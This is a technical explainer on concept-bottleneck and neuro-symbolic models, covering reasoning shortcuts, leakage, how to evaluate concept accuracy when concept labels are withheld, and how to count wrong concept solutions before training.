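# Measuring concept accuracy in concept-bottleneck models when the true concepts are withheld, and detecting shortcut learning

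## Concept-bottleneck models trained without concept labels

A concept-bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that makes predictions in two steps. First, a concept extractor g maps an input x, such as a photograph, to a short list of concepts, which are properties that people have words for, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the presence of a bone spur in a knee. Then an inference layer f maps those concepts to a label, such as the bird's species or the severity of the patient's arthritis. The prediction is therefore f(g(x)). The concepts are called a bottleneck because f receives no other information about the input.

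Researchers built models with this structure to recognise faces and animals as early as 2009, but ordinary networks, which go straight from input to label, soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea and gave it its current name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They turned an ordinary network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, then training each unit to match its concept. They tested this on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical findings as concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. On the x-rays, the CBMs predicted severity as well as an ordinary network or slightly better. On the birds, the best CBM misidentified the species in 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for the ordinary network, and got about 3% of the attributes wrong.

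### Training with and without concept labels

Those results depend on richly annotated data. Every training x-ray came with its severity grade and also with the true value of all ten concepts. When Koh and colleagues trained both parts of the model together, they minimised a sum of two penalties, one for wrong labels and one for wrong concepts:

total loss = label loss + λ × concept loss

λ sets how much the concepts count in training, and when it is zero the second term drops out. The network still has its narrow layer, but nothing in training ties a unit of that layer to bone spurs or any other named concept. Koh and colleagues ran this version as a control and called it the "standard model". They fitted linear classifiers to its internal activations to check whether it had learned the bird attributes anyway. The classifiers got about 9% of the attributes wrong, roughly three times the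 error of the CBMs.

Training on labels alone is nonetheless normal for neuro-symbolic models, a closely related family that combines a neural concept extractor with logical rules relating concepts to labels. Developers usually write the inference layer themselves, as a fixed rule, and train only the extractor. The two small tasks below show that the extractor can learn the wrong concepts even when the rule and the predicted labels are correct. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) reports that the general consensus had been that the concepts should also be correct in that case.

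Other CBMs must also learn the inference layer from the task labels. Their learned concepts are unnamed, so users must work out after training which output stands for which concept, for instance by comparing the outputs with annotations (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025, *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*).

### Why the labels are missing

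The main reason to train without concept labels is the cost of collecting them. One judgement per attribute per photograph comes to about 1.3 million judgements for the bird data alone. Paying for labels also doesn't guarantee their quality. The bird annotations were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species, so every crow in the training data is labelled as having black wings if most crows are. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) adds that developers can rarely list in advance all the concepts that a future task will need.

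Without concept labels, some developers take annotations from foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks, and others let an algorithm discover concepts without supervision. Bortolotti and colleagues describe the annotations from foundation models as potentially unreliable. Collecting concept labels can also be worth the effort. On the x-rays, one kind of CBM reached the standard model's accuracy with about a quarter of the data, and a doctor who is already looking at an image may be able to note a few more findings with little effort.

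### Two running examples

In the digit task, the input is a pair of images of handwritten digits, and the label is whether their sum is odd. The concepts are the two digits, each with ten possible states, 0 to 9. The inference layer adds them and checks whether the result is odd. For images of a 7 and a 2, an extractor with correct concepts outputs 7 and 2, and the inference layer adds them to get 9 and outputs the label "odd".

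A second extractor outputs 1 for every odd digit and 0 for every even one. For the same two images it outputs 1 and 0, the sum is 1, and the label is again "odd". It gets the label right for every pair, because whether a sum is odd depends only on which of its terms are odd. But it identifies a digit correctly only when the digit is 0 or 1. Bortolotti and colleagues use this case to show that label accuracy cannot distinguish the two extractors.

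If the inference layer is also learned, a model can get both the concepts and the inference layer wrong and still fit the training labels. Suppose the training set contains pairs of two even digits, pairs of two odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one, but no pairs in the opposite order. A model can then reduce each digit to 1 or 0 as before and subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct label for every training pair: 0 for two even or two odd digits, and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one. But for an even digit followed by an odd one, the model outputs −1, which is not a valid label.

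The driving task has higher stakes. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, take it in simplified form from a dataset of dashcam images. The concepts are "pedestrian" and "red light", and the fixed rule is that the car must stop if either is present. Consider an extractor that outputs "red light" for red lights and pedestrians alike, and never outputs "pedestrian":

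| Scene | True concepts | Predicted concepts | Decision from predicted concepts | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | neither | neither | go | go |
| Red light only | red light | red light | stop | stop |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | stop | stop |
| Pedestrian and red light | both | red light | stop | stop |

Every decision is correct, and more training images of the same four kinds would not change that.

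The training loss has the same ambiguity. A concept extractor usually outputs probabilities. For one image, it might output 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". If the model treats the two concepts as independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. Swapping the two numbers leaves the probability of "stop" at 0.92. The label loss depends on the concepts only through this probability, so it is the same for both outputs, and training on it does not favour the correct one.

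### What correct concepts are good for

People who choose a CBM over an ordinary network generally want more than accurate labels. For a user who wants only accurate labels, wrong concepts don't matter. Marconato and colleagues state in their overview that models with wrong concepts can predict labels just as accurately as models with right ones, and that their predictions still obey the rule.

One example is the model's explanation of its decision. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the faulty model's explanation is a red light that is not there. An engineer who reads it is misled about both the scene and the model.

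Users may also want to correct the model. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that concept, and the inference layer then computes a new label. In simulations, Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted x-ray concepts with their true values and cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The benefit depended on concepts that meant what their names implied. In a version that put very little weight on the concept loss, supplying the true values made the predictions slightly worse. In the driving task, a truthful correction could be dangerous, because telling the faulty model that there is no red light removes the only concept that was making it stop, and the car drives on towards the pedestrian. Accurate concepts are not enough to ensure good corrections, though. Koh and colleagues found that models with similar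 concept accuracy could respond quite differently to the same corrections, depending on the form of the inference layer.

An extractor that really recognises pedestrians can also be reused in any later system whose rules mention pedestrians. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues imagine moving the driving model into an autonomous ambulance, with an added rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency. The faulty extractor labels a pedestrian as a red light, so in an emergency the ambulance does not stop for the pedestrian.

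The problem also arises when a model learns one task after another. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that must decide whether two objects have the same colour. It first trains on grey and red objects and learns those two colours correctly. It then trains only on green and blue objects, and can solve both tasks by sorting all four colours into two concepts. It could then fail on a later task that mixes, for example, red and green objects. Formal verification has a similar weakness, because a proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true gives little assurance if that concept never becomes true.

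### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

To find such faults, evaluators compare predicted concepts with true ones, mostly using a few standard scores. Label accuracy is the share of final labels the model predicts correctly, and concept accuracy is the share of concepts it predicts correctly. The two can differ widely, as they do in the faulty driving model.

Accuracy can make a model look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose 10 of 100 dashcam images contain a pedestrian. A model outputs "pedestrian" for 8 images and is right about 6 of them, so it raises 2 false alarms and misses 4 of the images with pedestrians. It is correct on the remaining 88 images.

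- Accuracy is (6 + 88) / 100 = 0.94.
- Precision is the share of the model's "pedestrian" outputs that are correct: 6 / 8 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the real pedestrians that the model finds: 6 / 10 = 0.60.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.90 / 1.35, or about 0.67.

F1 lies between precision and recall, nearer the lower of the two, so it is high only when both are high. A model that never outputs "pedestrian" still has an accuracy of 0.90 on these images, but its recall is 0, and evaluators conventionally set its F1 to 0 as well. For a concept with more than two states, such as a digit, they compute an F1 for each state and average the results.

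### Three failures that share a name

Researchers use "shortcut" loosely for three different failures, which do not all affect a concept score in the same way.

Wrong concepts that still produce right labels are a *reasoning shortcut*. The faulty extractors in the digit and driving tasks are examples. Researchers had noticed such cases since at least 2018, and Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues gave them this name in 2023. (Others had used the phrase in 2019 for question-answering models that match keywords and skip the intended chain of facts.) Later that year, in their paper on neuro-symbolic concepts, Marconato and colleagues formally defined a reasoning shortcut as a model that fits the training labels as well as any model of its kind can, but whose concepts differ from the true ones, so better optimisation will not remove it. Bortolotti and colleagues extended the idea to models that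 also learn the inference layer, and call the result a *joint* reasoning shortcut, of which the subtracting model in the digit task is an example.

A *spurious-feature shortcut* is a prediction based on something that merely accompanies the concept or label in the data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought scattered older observations together under the term "shortcut learning". It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One of its examples is a network that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach. Another is a pneumonia detector that identified which hospital an x-ray came from, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied on that hospital's pneumonia rate. In a CBM, the equivalent would be an extractor that outputs "pedestrian" whenever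 the image contains a zebra crossing. Its outputs would mostly be correct as long as crossings and pedestrians appeared together, and Koh and colleagues warn in a footnote that such a model can reach high concept accuracy on skewed data. A reasoning shortcut doesn't depend on such a correlation and can survive a complete and error-free training set, because the wrong concepts also satisfy the rule.

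*Leakage* is label information in the concept scores beyond what the named concepts express. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows an example. The researchers took handwritten digits, half odd and half even, removed every 4 and 5, and trained an extractor for just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so they cannot distinguish odd from even, and a guess would be right 50% of the time. A second network that received only the extractor's two probabilities was right 69% of the time. This is possible because a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance differs from digit to digit, so the scores contain information about the image that the concept "is a 4" does not express.

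A model can leak even when its yes-or-no concepts are correct. Many researchers hold that leakage makes a CBM uninterpretable, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful, even necessary, when the listed concepts are too few to determine the label. He also objects to treating leakage and shortcut learning as one problem, because networks without concepts learn shortcuts too.

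## Withholding the true concept labels

To find out which concepts a model learns from task labels, an evaluator has to withhold every other source of concept information. Removing the concept loss is not enough, because a model can also learn the true concepts from pretraining on other data, and developers can unintentionally pass them on when they choose which trained model to keep.

### How much to withhold

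In the strictest set-up, the model receives no concept labels. Bortolotti and colleagues trained most of their models this way in 2025. Developers still fix how many concepts the model has and how many states each can take, and a neuro-symbolic model may also receive the rule. In the digit task, Bortolotti and colleagues applied one extractor to each digit separately, so the model could not mix up the two images. For rendered scenes with several objects, they fine-tuned an object detector on bounding boxes from the training set and passed each object to the model as a separate crop. A bounding box shows which pixels belong together but doesn't reveal an object's colour.

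A developer can instead label a few states and hide the rest. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) did this with the CBMs it tested on rsbench, a collection of tasks prone to reasoning shortcuts. In a digit-addition task, the CBM got 100 labelled examples, all 3s, 4s, 8s and 9s. In a task about coloured shapes, it got 20 examples, for red, squares and circles. In a driving task, it got about 700, for nine of the 21 concepts.

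Labels for some of a concept's states can reveal the others by elimination. If a concept has only two states, a model that recognises one can also recognise the other, so Bortolotti and colleagues gave no concept labels in a task whose digits were only 0 or 1. The shapes task has three shapes, so labels for squares and circles largely reveal triangles, but if red is the only labelled colour, the model can still confuse blue with yellow.

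When a model has seen labels for some states, the evaluator should score those states separately. If all ten digits are equally common, an extractor that has learned only the four labelled digits and gets the other six wrong has a concept accuracy of 40%. The CBM in the digit-addition task had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the ten digits) of 0.44, which alone does not show whether it learned any digit from the task labels.

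Other methods use one labelled example of every state. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) trains a network that converts each image to a point in space. When the concept is a digit, the point for the labelled 7 becomes the prototype for "7", and the probability that a new image shows a 7 is proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the new image's point and that prototype. A weaker version needs labelled examples for only two states of each concept, and starts the other prototypes at random positions around the average of the known ones. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) also uses one labelled image per state, together with altered copies of it.

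Labelling ten digits takes little work, but it gives every state a name. The evaluator should then compare predictions with the true states directly, because matching them first would hide any errors in the names. Galván-López and colleagues report 96% digit accuracy, against 27% for an earlier method that uses no labelled images, but the ten labels may account for some of that gap. Developers should draw the labelled examples at random, because trying several 7s and keeping the one that gives the best concept score uses many more labels than they report.

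Finally, the concept labels can come from another AI model, usually a vision-language model, trained on images and text together. The CBM is then still trained on concept labels, although no person labels the training images. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) found that on some tasks such labels differ markedly from expert annotations. The labels used for scoring therefore have to come from a different source. If the same vision-language model supplies both sets, a high score shows only that the CBM agrees with that model.

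*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) combines machine labels with human labels for as little as 1% of the data. It uses the vision-language model's similarity measure to spread the human labels to the remaining images. An evaluator has to leave that 1% out of the scoring data.

### How hidden labels influence model selection

Developers usually train several models with different settings and random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a model's initial weights), and they save several versions of each model during training. If they use concept scores to choose among these versions, the withheld labels have influenced the result, even though no model trained on them.

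A task in rsbench shows how large the effect can be. The input is four handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the label is whether the number of 1s is odd. Each position has its own extractor. The label is still always correct if two or all four extractors swap 0 and 1. That gives eight solutions with perfect labels: one with no swaps, six with two swaps and one with four. Only the solution with no swaps has the right concepts, because the fixed rule determines what 0 and 1 mean here, so a swap counts as an error. Concept accuracy averages 50% over the eight solutions, and Bortolotti and colleagues measured 51% for a neuro-symbolic model and 50% for a CBM.

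If training reaches each of the eight solutions equally often, a single run has a one in eight chance of producing perfect concepts. A developer who trains ten models and keeps the one with the highest concept accuracy has a 74% chance of getting perfect concepts, although the training did nothing to favour them. Choosing by label accuracy would leave the chance at one in eight.

Early stopping can leak concept labels in the same way. Developers check a model on validation data after each pass through the training set and keep the version with the best score. The model's concepts can change between passes while its final predictions stay correct, so stopping at the best concept score selects a version whose concepts happened to be accurate at that point.

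In their 2025 experiments, Bortolotti and colleagues avoided this by stopping each run according to label F1 on the validation set. They also searched over three learning rates, five batch sizes and five strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which makes 75 combinations before counting the weights of any extra loss terms. When they compared ways of preventing shortcuts, they trained several models and kept only those with the best label F1. Label F1 is the only selection score they name. Choosing by label F1 also means that a low concept score can't be explained by the model failing to learn the task. The rsbench paper gives its selection score only as "macro f1", which could refer to labels or concepts.

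Published results can also leak concept labels. On a digit-addition task, Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM with and without an extra loss term that encourages the model to use all its states. Label F1 was 0.98 either way, but concept F1 was 0.99 with the term and 0.74 without it. Their stated reason for including the term, that it helps the model fit the data, is legitimate. But a developer who adopts it because of the concept scores is selecting on concept labels, even if someone else collected them.

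### Pretrained networks

For the driving scenes in rsbench, the CBM and the neuro-symbolic models used an extractor pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet's categories include traffic lights, so the extractor had probably learned something about them before it was trained on driving scenes. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, has probably learned even more of the concepts, since captions often mention people, cars and signs.

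A researcher who claims that task labels were enough to teach the concepts has to rule out pretraining as the source. Where the concepts came from makes no difference to someone deciding whether to use a particular model. One way to test the claim is to train the same extractor from random weights and compare the scores. Another is to freeze the pretrained network before any training on task labels, fit a simple classifier for each concept on its outputs, and measure how accurate the classifiers are.

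Pretraining does not guarantee correct concepts, though. One of the neuro-symbolic models that Bortolotti and colleagues built on the ImageNet extractor had an average concept F1 of only 0.49.

### Three uses of the data

The evaluator should divide the data into three parts before training starts:

1. Training data, with task labels only. Developers can set aside some of it as validation data for choosing settings and stopping points, again without concept labels.
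2. Matching data, with concept labels. Once the model is final, the evaluator uses this part to work out which true state each predicted state stands for.
3. Scoring data, also with concept labels. The evaluator uses it once, after fixing the matching.

Bortolotti and colleagues did not separate the second and third parts. They fitted the matching and computed the concept scores on the same test data. This tends to make scores too high, because the matching can fit chance agreements in that data.

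A model that guesses at random between two states has an expected accuracy of 50% if the matching is fixed in advance. If the evaluator instead tries both ways of naming the states on 100 test images and keeps the better one, the expected accuracy rises to 54%, a bias of 4 percentage points. With 10,000 images, the bias is only 0.4 points. The digit test set that Bortolotti and colleagues used has 6,000 pairs, or about 1,200 images of each digit, so the bias there is probably negligible. It could matter for a state that appears in only five test images, especially in macro-F1, which weights every state equally.

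Some evaluations also need concept labels to train classifiers. An ordinary network has no concept outputs, so Bortolotti and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each concept on the network's internal activations, with the true concepts as targets. These labels should come from the matching data too.

The split should also keep copies of the same image together. The digit-addition dataset contains 60,000 pairs, or 120,000 digits, drawn from the 70,000 images in MNIST, so some images must appear more than once. If the same image is in both the training and the scoring data, the score partly reflects memorization.

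Software can also expose the true concepts by accident. In the example code for rsbench, every training batch contains the images, the task labels and the true concepts, and the code passes the concepts to the loss function. A setting controls what percentage of the concept labels the model may use. Deleting the concepts from the training and validation files is safer, because a wrong setting then can't reveal them.

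### Where the true labels come from

A concept score is only as reliable as its labels. The most exact labels come from a program that generates the images. The generator for SDD-OIA, the synthetic driving dataset in rsbench, first picks an action such as "stop", then concepts that lead to that action, then objects that display those concepts. It places the objects where the car's camera can see them and renders the scene. The concept labels are correct because the program built the image from them.

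Even exact labels can be an unfair test of a model if the image doesn't show what they describe. Another rsbench generator, for example, lets users choose whether objects may hide one another, and no model could determine a hidden object's label from the image.

BDD-OIA is the real-world counterpart of SDD-OIA and consists of annotated dashcam images. Both datasets use the same four actions, the same 21 yes-or-no concepts and, by default, the same traffic rules.

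| | SDD-OIA | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|
| Images | rendered 3D scenes | dashcam images |
| Size in pixels | 469 × 387 | 1280 × 720 |
| Source of concept labels | the generator | annotators |
| Training images | 6,820 | 16,082 |
| Validation images | 1,464 | 2,270 |
| Test images | 1,464 | 4,572 |
| Out-of-distribution images | 1,000 | none |

Annotators' mistakes can lower the score of a perfect concept extractor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images contain a pedestrian and the annotators get 5% of the images wrong, whether or not a pedestrian is present. They miss 5 pedestrians and mark 45 that are not there. A perfect extractor agrees with them on 95% of images, but its F1 for "pedestrian" is only 0.79, because 45 of the 140 images they marked contain no pedestrian. An evaluator who doesn't know the annotators' error rate could take this for a fault in the extractor. Having a second annotator relabel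 a sample of the images can help estimate that rate.

SDD-OIA is therefore better for testing whether a model can learn the right concepts from task labels. But its scenes are artificial, and its generator makes all the actions equally common, which they are not on real roads. BDD-OIA tests a model on real images, but a lower score there may come from harder images or annotation errors, and the score alone can't distinguish between them.

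Labels copied to every member of a class are the hardest to interpret. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave each species the majority value of every attribute, so a crow photographed with its wings out of view is still labelled as having black wings. A model could get every concept right by identifying the species and predicting the attributes assigned to it, without detecting any of them in the photograph. A model that correctly predicted the colour of an unusual pale crow would be marked wrong. Copied labels can show whether the predicted concepts fit the species, but testing whether the model detects them in a particular photograph requires labels for that photograph.

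### What to report with a concept score

A reader needs the following information to interpret a concept score:

- how many concept labels the model received, for which states, and whether they came from people or another model
- what else the developers supplied, such as the rule, the number of states, or bounding boxes
- what data they used for pretraining, and how well the pretrained network already recognised the concepts
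- which score they used for early stopping, for choosing settings and for choosing seeds, and whether it measured labels or concepts
- how many models they trained, how many they left out of the results, and why
- which data they used for matching and which for scoring, how large each part was, and whether any images appear in more than one part
- where the true concept labels came from, how often they are wrong, and whether the image always shows what they describe
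- the score for each state, with any states that had labels in training marked
- the label score on the same data, so that readers can distinguish a model with wrong concepts from one that never learned the task

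## Counting the wrong concept solutions before training

Before training, a developer can check whether the task labels determine the concepts by counting the ways to assign concepts to inputs that would give every training label correctly. This requires only the rule that relates concepts to labels and a list of the concept combinations in the training data. If only the correct assignment works, a model that fits every label must have the correct concepts. Otherwise, a model can fit every label with wrong concepts.

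### The extractor as a map between states

The count rests on two assumptions about the data:

- The input determines the true concepts. Every image of a 7 can be recognised as a 7.
- The true concepts determine the label. Two digits have only one sum, and it is either odd or even.

If both hold, the images themselves drop out of the problem, and all that matters is which predicted states the extractor outputs for which true states. Write c for a combination of true concepts and α(c) for the combination that the extractor outputs. For images of a 7 and a 2, the extractor that reduces digits to 1 or 0 gives α(7, 2) = (1, 0). A model with inference layer f fits the training labels if

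f(α(c)) = f*(c) for every combination c in the training data,

where f* is the true rule. When developers supply the rule, f is the same as f*, and the only question is how many maps α satisfy the equation. Marconato and colleagues derived this count in their paper on neuro-symbolic concepts. It always includes the correct map, so the number of reasoning shortcuts is the count minus one.

### A two-bit example

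Suppose the input is two images, each of a 0 or a 1, and the same extractor processes each image separately. The extractor can map 0 and 1 to concept values in only four ways. For each way, the table shows the labels that a fixed rule would produce for the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), in that order. XOR is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1.

| Extractor | Label is the sum | Label is XOR |
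|---|---|---|
| Keeps 0 and 1 as they are | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Swaps 0 and 1 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Always outputs 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Always outputs 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The top row contains the correct labels. For the sum, no other row matches the top row, so the labels determine the concepts. For XOR, the swap row also matches, so there is one reasoning shortcut even though the training data contain every possible pair.

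Missing pairs can also create shortcuts in the sum task. If the training data contain only (0, 1) and (1, 0), every sum is 1 and the swap fits the data. Adding a single (0, 0) pair rules out the swap.

The same reasoning works for ten digits. When the label is the sum, a pair of equal digits determines what the extractor must output for that digit. For example, two 7s add up to 14, and 7 is the only digit that gives 14 when added to itself. Training on all 100 pairs therefore leaves no shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues also describe a version that keeps only 16 of the pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A model trained on those pairs can exchange the even digits for odd ones and still get every sum right.

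In the digit task, where the label is only whether the sum is odd, many wrong extractors fit the labels when training includes every pair of digits. An extractor fits if it keeps the parity of every digit or flips the parity of every digit. Either way, it has five choices for each of the ten digits, so 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 maps fit, and only one of them is correct.

### Why the architecture matters

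These counts assume that the extractor processes one digit at a time. If it processes the whole input at once, each predicted concept can depend on everything in the input, so many more maps are possible. In the driving task, "neither" is the only predicted combination that lets the car go, so a clear road must map to it. Each of the three scenes in which the car must stop can map to any of the three combinations that stop it, which gives 3³ = 27 maps, 26 of them wrong.

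The difference grows quickly. Take three bits whose label is their AND, which is 1 only if all three bits are 1. An unrestricted extractor can permute or merge the seven combinations with label 0 in 7⁷ = 823,543 ways. If each bit has its own extractor that sees only that bit, only the correct map remains.

Marconato and colleagues tested this on digit addition and three-bit XOR, with all combinations in the training data. For each of three neuro-symbolic methods, they trained models until 30 fit the labels almost perfectly. When the extractor could mix the concepts, between 83% and 100% of those models had learned a shortcut, depending on the method and task. When the models had to extract each concept separately, none had. The count predicts this result for digit addition. It also does so for three-bit XOR if the bits share one extractor, because a shared extractor that swaps 0 and 1 does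 so in all three bits, which changes the XOR, whereas separate extractors could swap them in only two, which doesn't.

### Counting by computer

For larger tasks, the number of candidate maps is far too large to check one by one. The rsbench collection therefore includes a program called countrss, which turns the question into a logic problem. As Bortolotti and colleagues describe it, the program works as follows:

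1. It represents a candidate map as a table of zeros and ones, in which a one means that a certain true state becomes a certain predicted state.
2. It adds the condition that each true state becomes exactly one predicted state. Several true states may still become the same one.
3. It adds restrictions from the architecture. For example, it can require each predicted concept to depend on only one true concept.
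4. For every concept combination in the training data, it adds the condition that the rule gives the correct label for the predicted concepts.
5. It passes all the conditions to a model counter, a standard program that counts the solutions of a logical formula, either exactly or, for harder tasks, approximately.

Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrated the program on AND and XOR of three bits:

| Training data | AND | XOR |
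|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One example with label 1 | 48 | 192 |
| One example with label 0 | 336 | 192 |

The paper calls these figures numbers of reasoning shortcuts, but they also include the correct solution and solutions that get every bit right but list the bits in a different order. Counting by hand gives all five published figures if each predicted bit depends on a different true bit and has its own map. With three bits, there are 6 ways to match predicted bits to true bits, and each bit has the four possible maps from the two-bit example, so there are 6 × 4³ = 384 candidates.

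With complete data, AND allows only the map that keeps 0 and 1 as they are, so its 6 solutions are the 6 orders of the three bits. XOR also allows swapping 0 and 1 in any two of the bits, which gives four choices of maps (no swap, or a swap in one of three pairs) and 6 × 4 = 24 solutions. If each extractor receives only the image at its own position, the order is fixed, and the counts fall to 1 for AND and 4 for XOR. One solution in each count is the correct one, so AND has no shortcuts and XOR has three.

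With one training example, the maps only have to produce one correct label. For XOR, half of the eight possible outputs give the correct label, which leaves 192 of the 384 candidates. For AND, only one output gives a label of 1, so a positive example leaves 48 candidates. The other seven give 0, so a negative example leaves 336. A positive example of AND therefore rules out many more candidates than a negative one.

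A developer can also use the count to compare remedies before applying any of them. In the two-bit XOR task, either one labelled image of a 0 or a second task with the same concepts, such as predicting whether both bits are 1, rules out the swap. Another common remedy is to penalise a model if it cannot reconstruct the image from its concepts and a separate description of the handwriting style. In theory, this rules out maps that merge states, but not the XOR swap, which merges none. In the digit task it would cut the 19.5 million maps to 28,800, because the extractor could still permute digits within the even and odd groups and exchange the two groups.

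### Correct up to renaming

If the model also learns its inference layer, the predicted states have no fixed names, so some maps that would be errors under a fixed rule only rename the concepts and are harmless. In the two-bit sum, an extractor that swaps 0 and 1 outputs (1, 1) for (0, 0), and a fixed rule would give a sum of 2 instead of 0. A learned inference layer can compute 2 minus the sum of the predicted bits, which is correct for every pair.

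Bortolotti and colleagues define precisely when this is the case, and call it having the "intended semantics". A model is correct up to renaming if there is a reordering π of the concepts, and for each concept a one-to-one renaming of its states (together written ψ), such that

α(c) = ψ(π(c)) for every combination c of true concepts, and

f(d) = f*(π⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(d))) for every combination d of predicted concepts.

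The upper equation means that each predicted concept corresponds to exactly one true concept, with no states merged or mixed. The lower equation means that the inference layer undoes the renaming and reordering, then applies the true rule. Together they ensure that the model predicts the right label for every combination of concepts, including those absent from the training data.

The XOR swap is thus a shortcut if the rule is fixed, because a fixed rule gives 0 and 1 their meaning, but only a renaming if the rule is learned. If an extractor instead merges states, for example by outputting the same state for every odd digit, no renaming can recover which digit it was given.

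### Joint reasoning shortcuts

A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the training labels as well as possible without being correct up to renaming. It can go wrong in three ways:

- The inference layer is right but the concepts are wrong, as with an ordinary reasoning shortcut.
- The concepts are right up to renaming but the inference layer is wrong.
- Both are wrong, as in the model that reduces digits to 1 or 0 and subtracts them.

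An inference layer can be wrong even when the concepts are correct if the training data lack some combinations of concepts. In the version of the digit task that leaves out pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one, 25 of the 100 digit pairs never appear. Even if the extractor recognises every digit, the inference layer can assign either label to each missing pair. So 2²⁵, or about 34 million, inference layers fit the training data. Only one is correct, but all of them would have a perfect concept score.

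Bortolotti and colleagues count joint shortcuts by taking the number of pairs of a map α and an inference layer f that fit the training labels, then subtracting the pairs that are correct up to renaming. For the two-bit XOR task with complete data and one shared extractor, the result is zero. The extractor can either keep 0 and 1 or swap them. Exactly one inference layer fits each choice, and both resulting pairs are correct up to renaming.

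With three or more digits, merging becomes possible. If the label is whether the sum of two digits is odd, a model can merge 0 and 2, for example. The researchers extended countrss to learned inference layers and ran it on small versions of this task with complete data, partly with an approximate counter:

| Digits used | Shortcuts, fixed rule | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused combinations |
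|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 0 to 3 | 63 | about 111,000 | about 127 |
| 0 to 4 | about 370 | about 116 million | about 1,400 |
| 0 to 5 | about 2,980 | about 445 billion | about 17,400 |

The main text of their paper gives 64 shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones for digits from 0 to 4, but those figures belong to the table's row for 0 to 3. A count by hand confirms this. With four digits, 32 maps either preserve every digit's parity or flip it for every digit. The published count also includes versions that reverse the order of the two digits, which doubles the total to 64, or 63 without the correct solution. For digits from 0 to 4, the same method gives 359 shortcuts, close to the table's approximate count, or 179 if the order is fixed.

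Most of the very large number of joint shortcuts differ only in how the inference layer would treat combinations that the extractor never outputs. With four digits there are 16 possible combinations, but an extractor that uses only two states outputs four of them. The inference layer can treat the other 12 in 2¹² = 4,096 ways without changing any prediction. The last column counts all of these as one shortcut, so it is a better guide to how many ways a model can go wrong. By that count, learning the inference layer roughly doubles the number of shortcuts with four digits and multiplies it by about 16 with eight.

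### When a count of zero is a guarantee

So far, we have assumed that the extractor gives one definite answer for each true state. Real extractors output probabilities, and can give different answers for two images of the same digit. If several definite maps fit the labels, mixtures of them can fit as well. In the digit task, an extractor could assign a 7 a probability of 0.5 for "1" and 0.5 for "3", and the total probability of an odd digit would still be 1. Any other split works equally well, so there are infinitely many such solutions.

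Not every mixture is available, though. In the two-bit XOR task, a half-and-half mixture of the correct map and the swap would output (0, 0) and (1, 1) with equal probability for a pair of 0s. An extractor that treats the bits as independent can't do this, because if it gives each bit a probability of 0.5, it also outputs (0, 1) or (1, 0) half the time, and the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

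The identifiability theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues gives conditions for safely ignoring uncertain extractors. Suppose that the input determines the concepts, the concepts determine the label, and the count of joint shortcuts with definite answers is zero. Then every model that fits the labels as well as possible is correct up to renaming, provided that its inference layer satisfies a condition called extremality.

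Extremality means that when the extractor divides its probability between two concept combinations that lead to different labels, the inference layer must be less certain of its label than it would be for at least one of the two combinations alone. In the two-bit sum task, suppose an extractor is certain that one bit is 1 but gives the other a probability of 0.9 for "0" and 0.1 for "1". An inference layer that passes these probabilities on gives the sum 1 a probability of only 0.9, so the label loss penalises the uncertainty about the second bit. A layer that rounded the 0.9 up to 1 would give the sum 1 a probability of 1, and the label loss would no longer push the extractor to remove that uncertainty.

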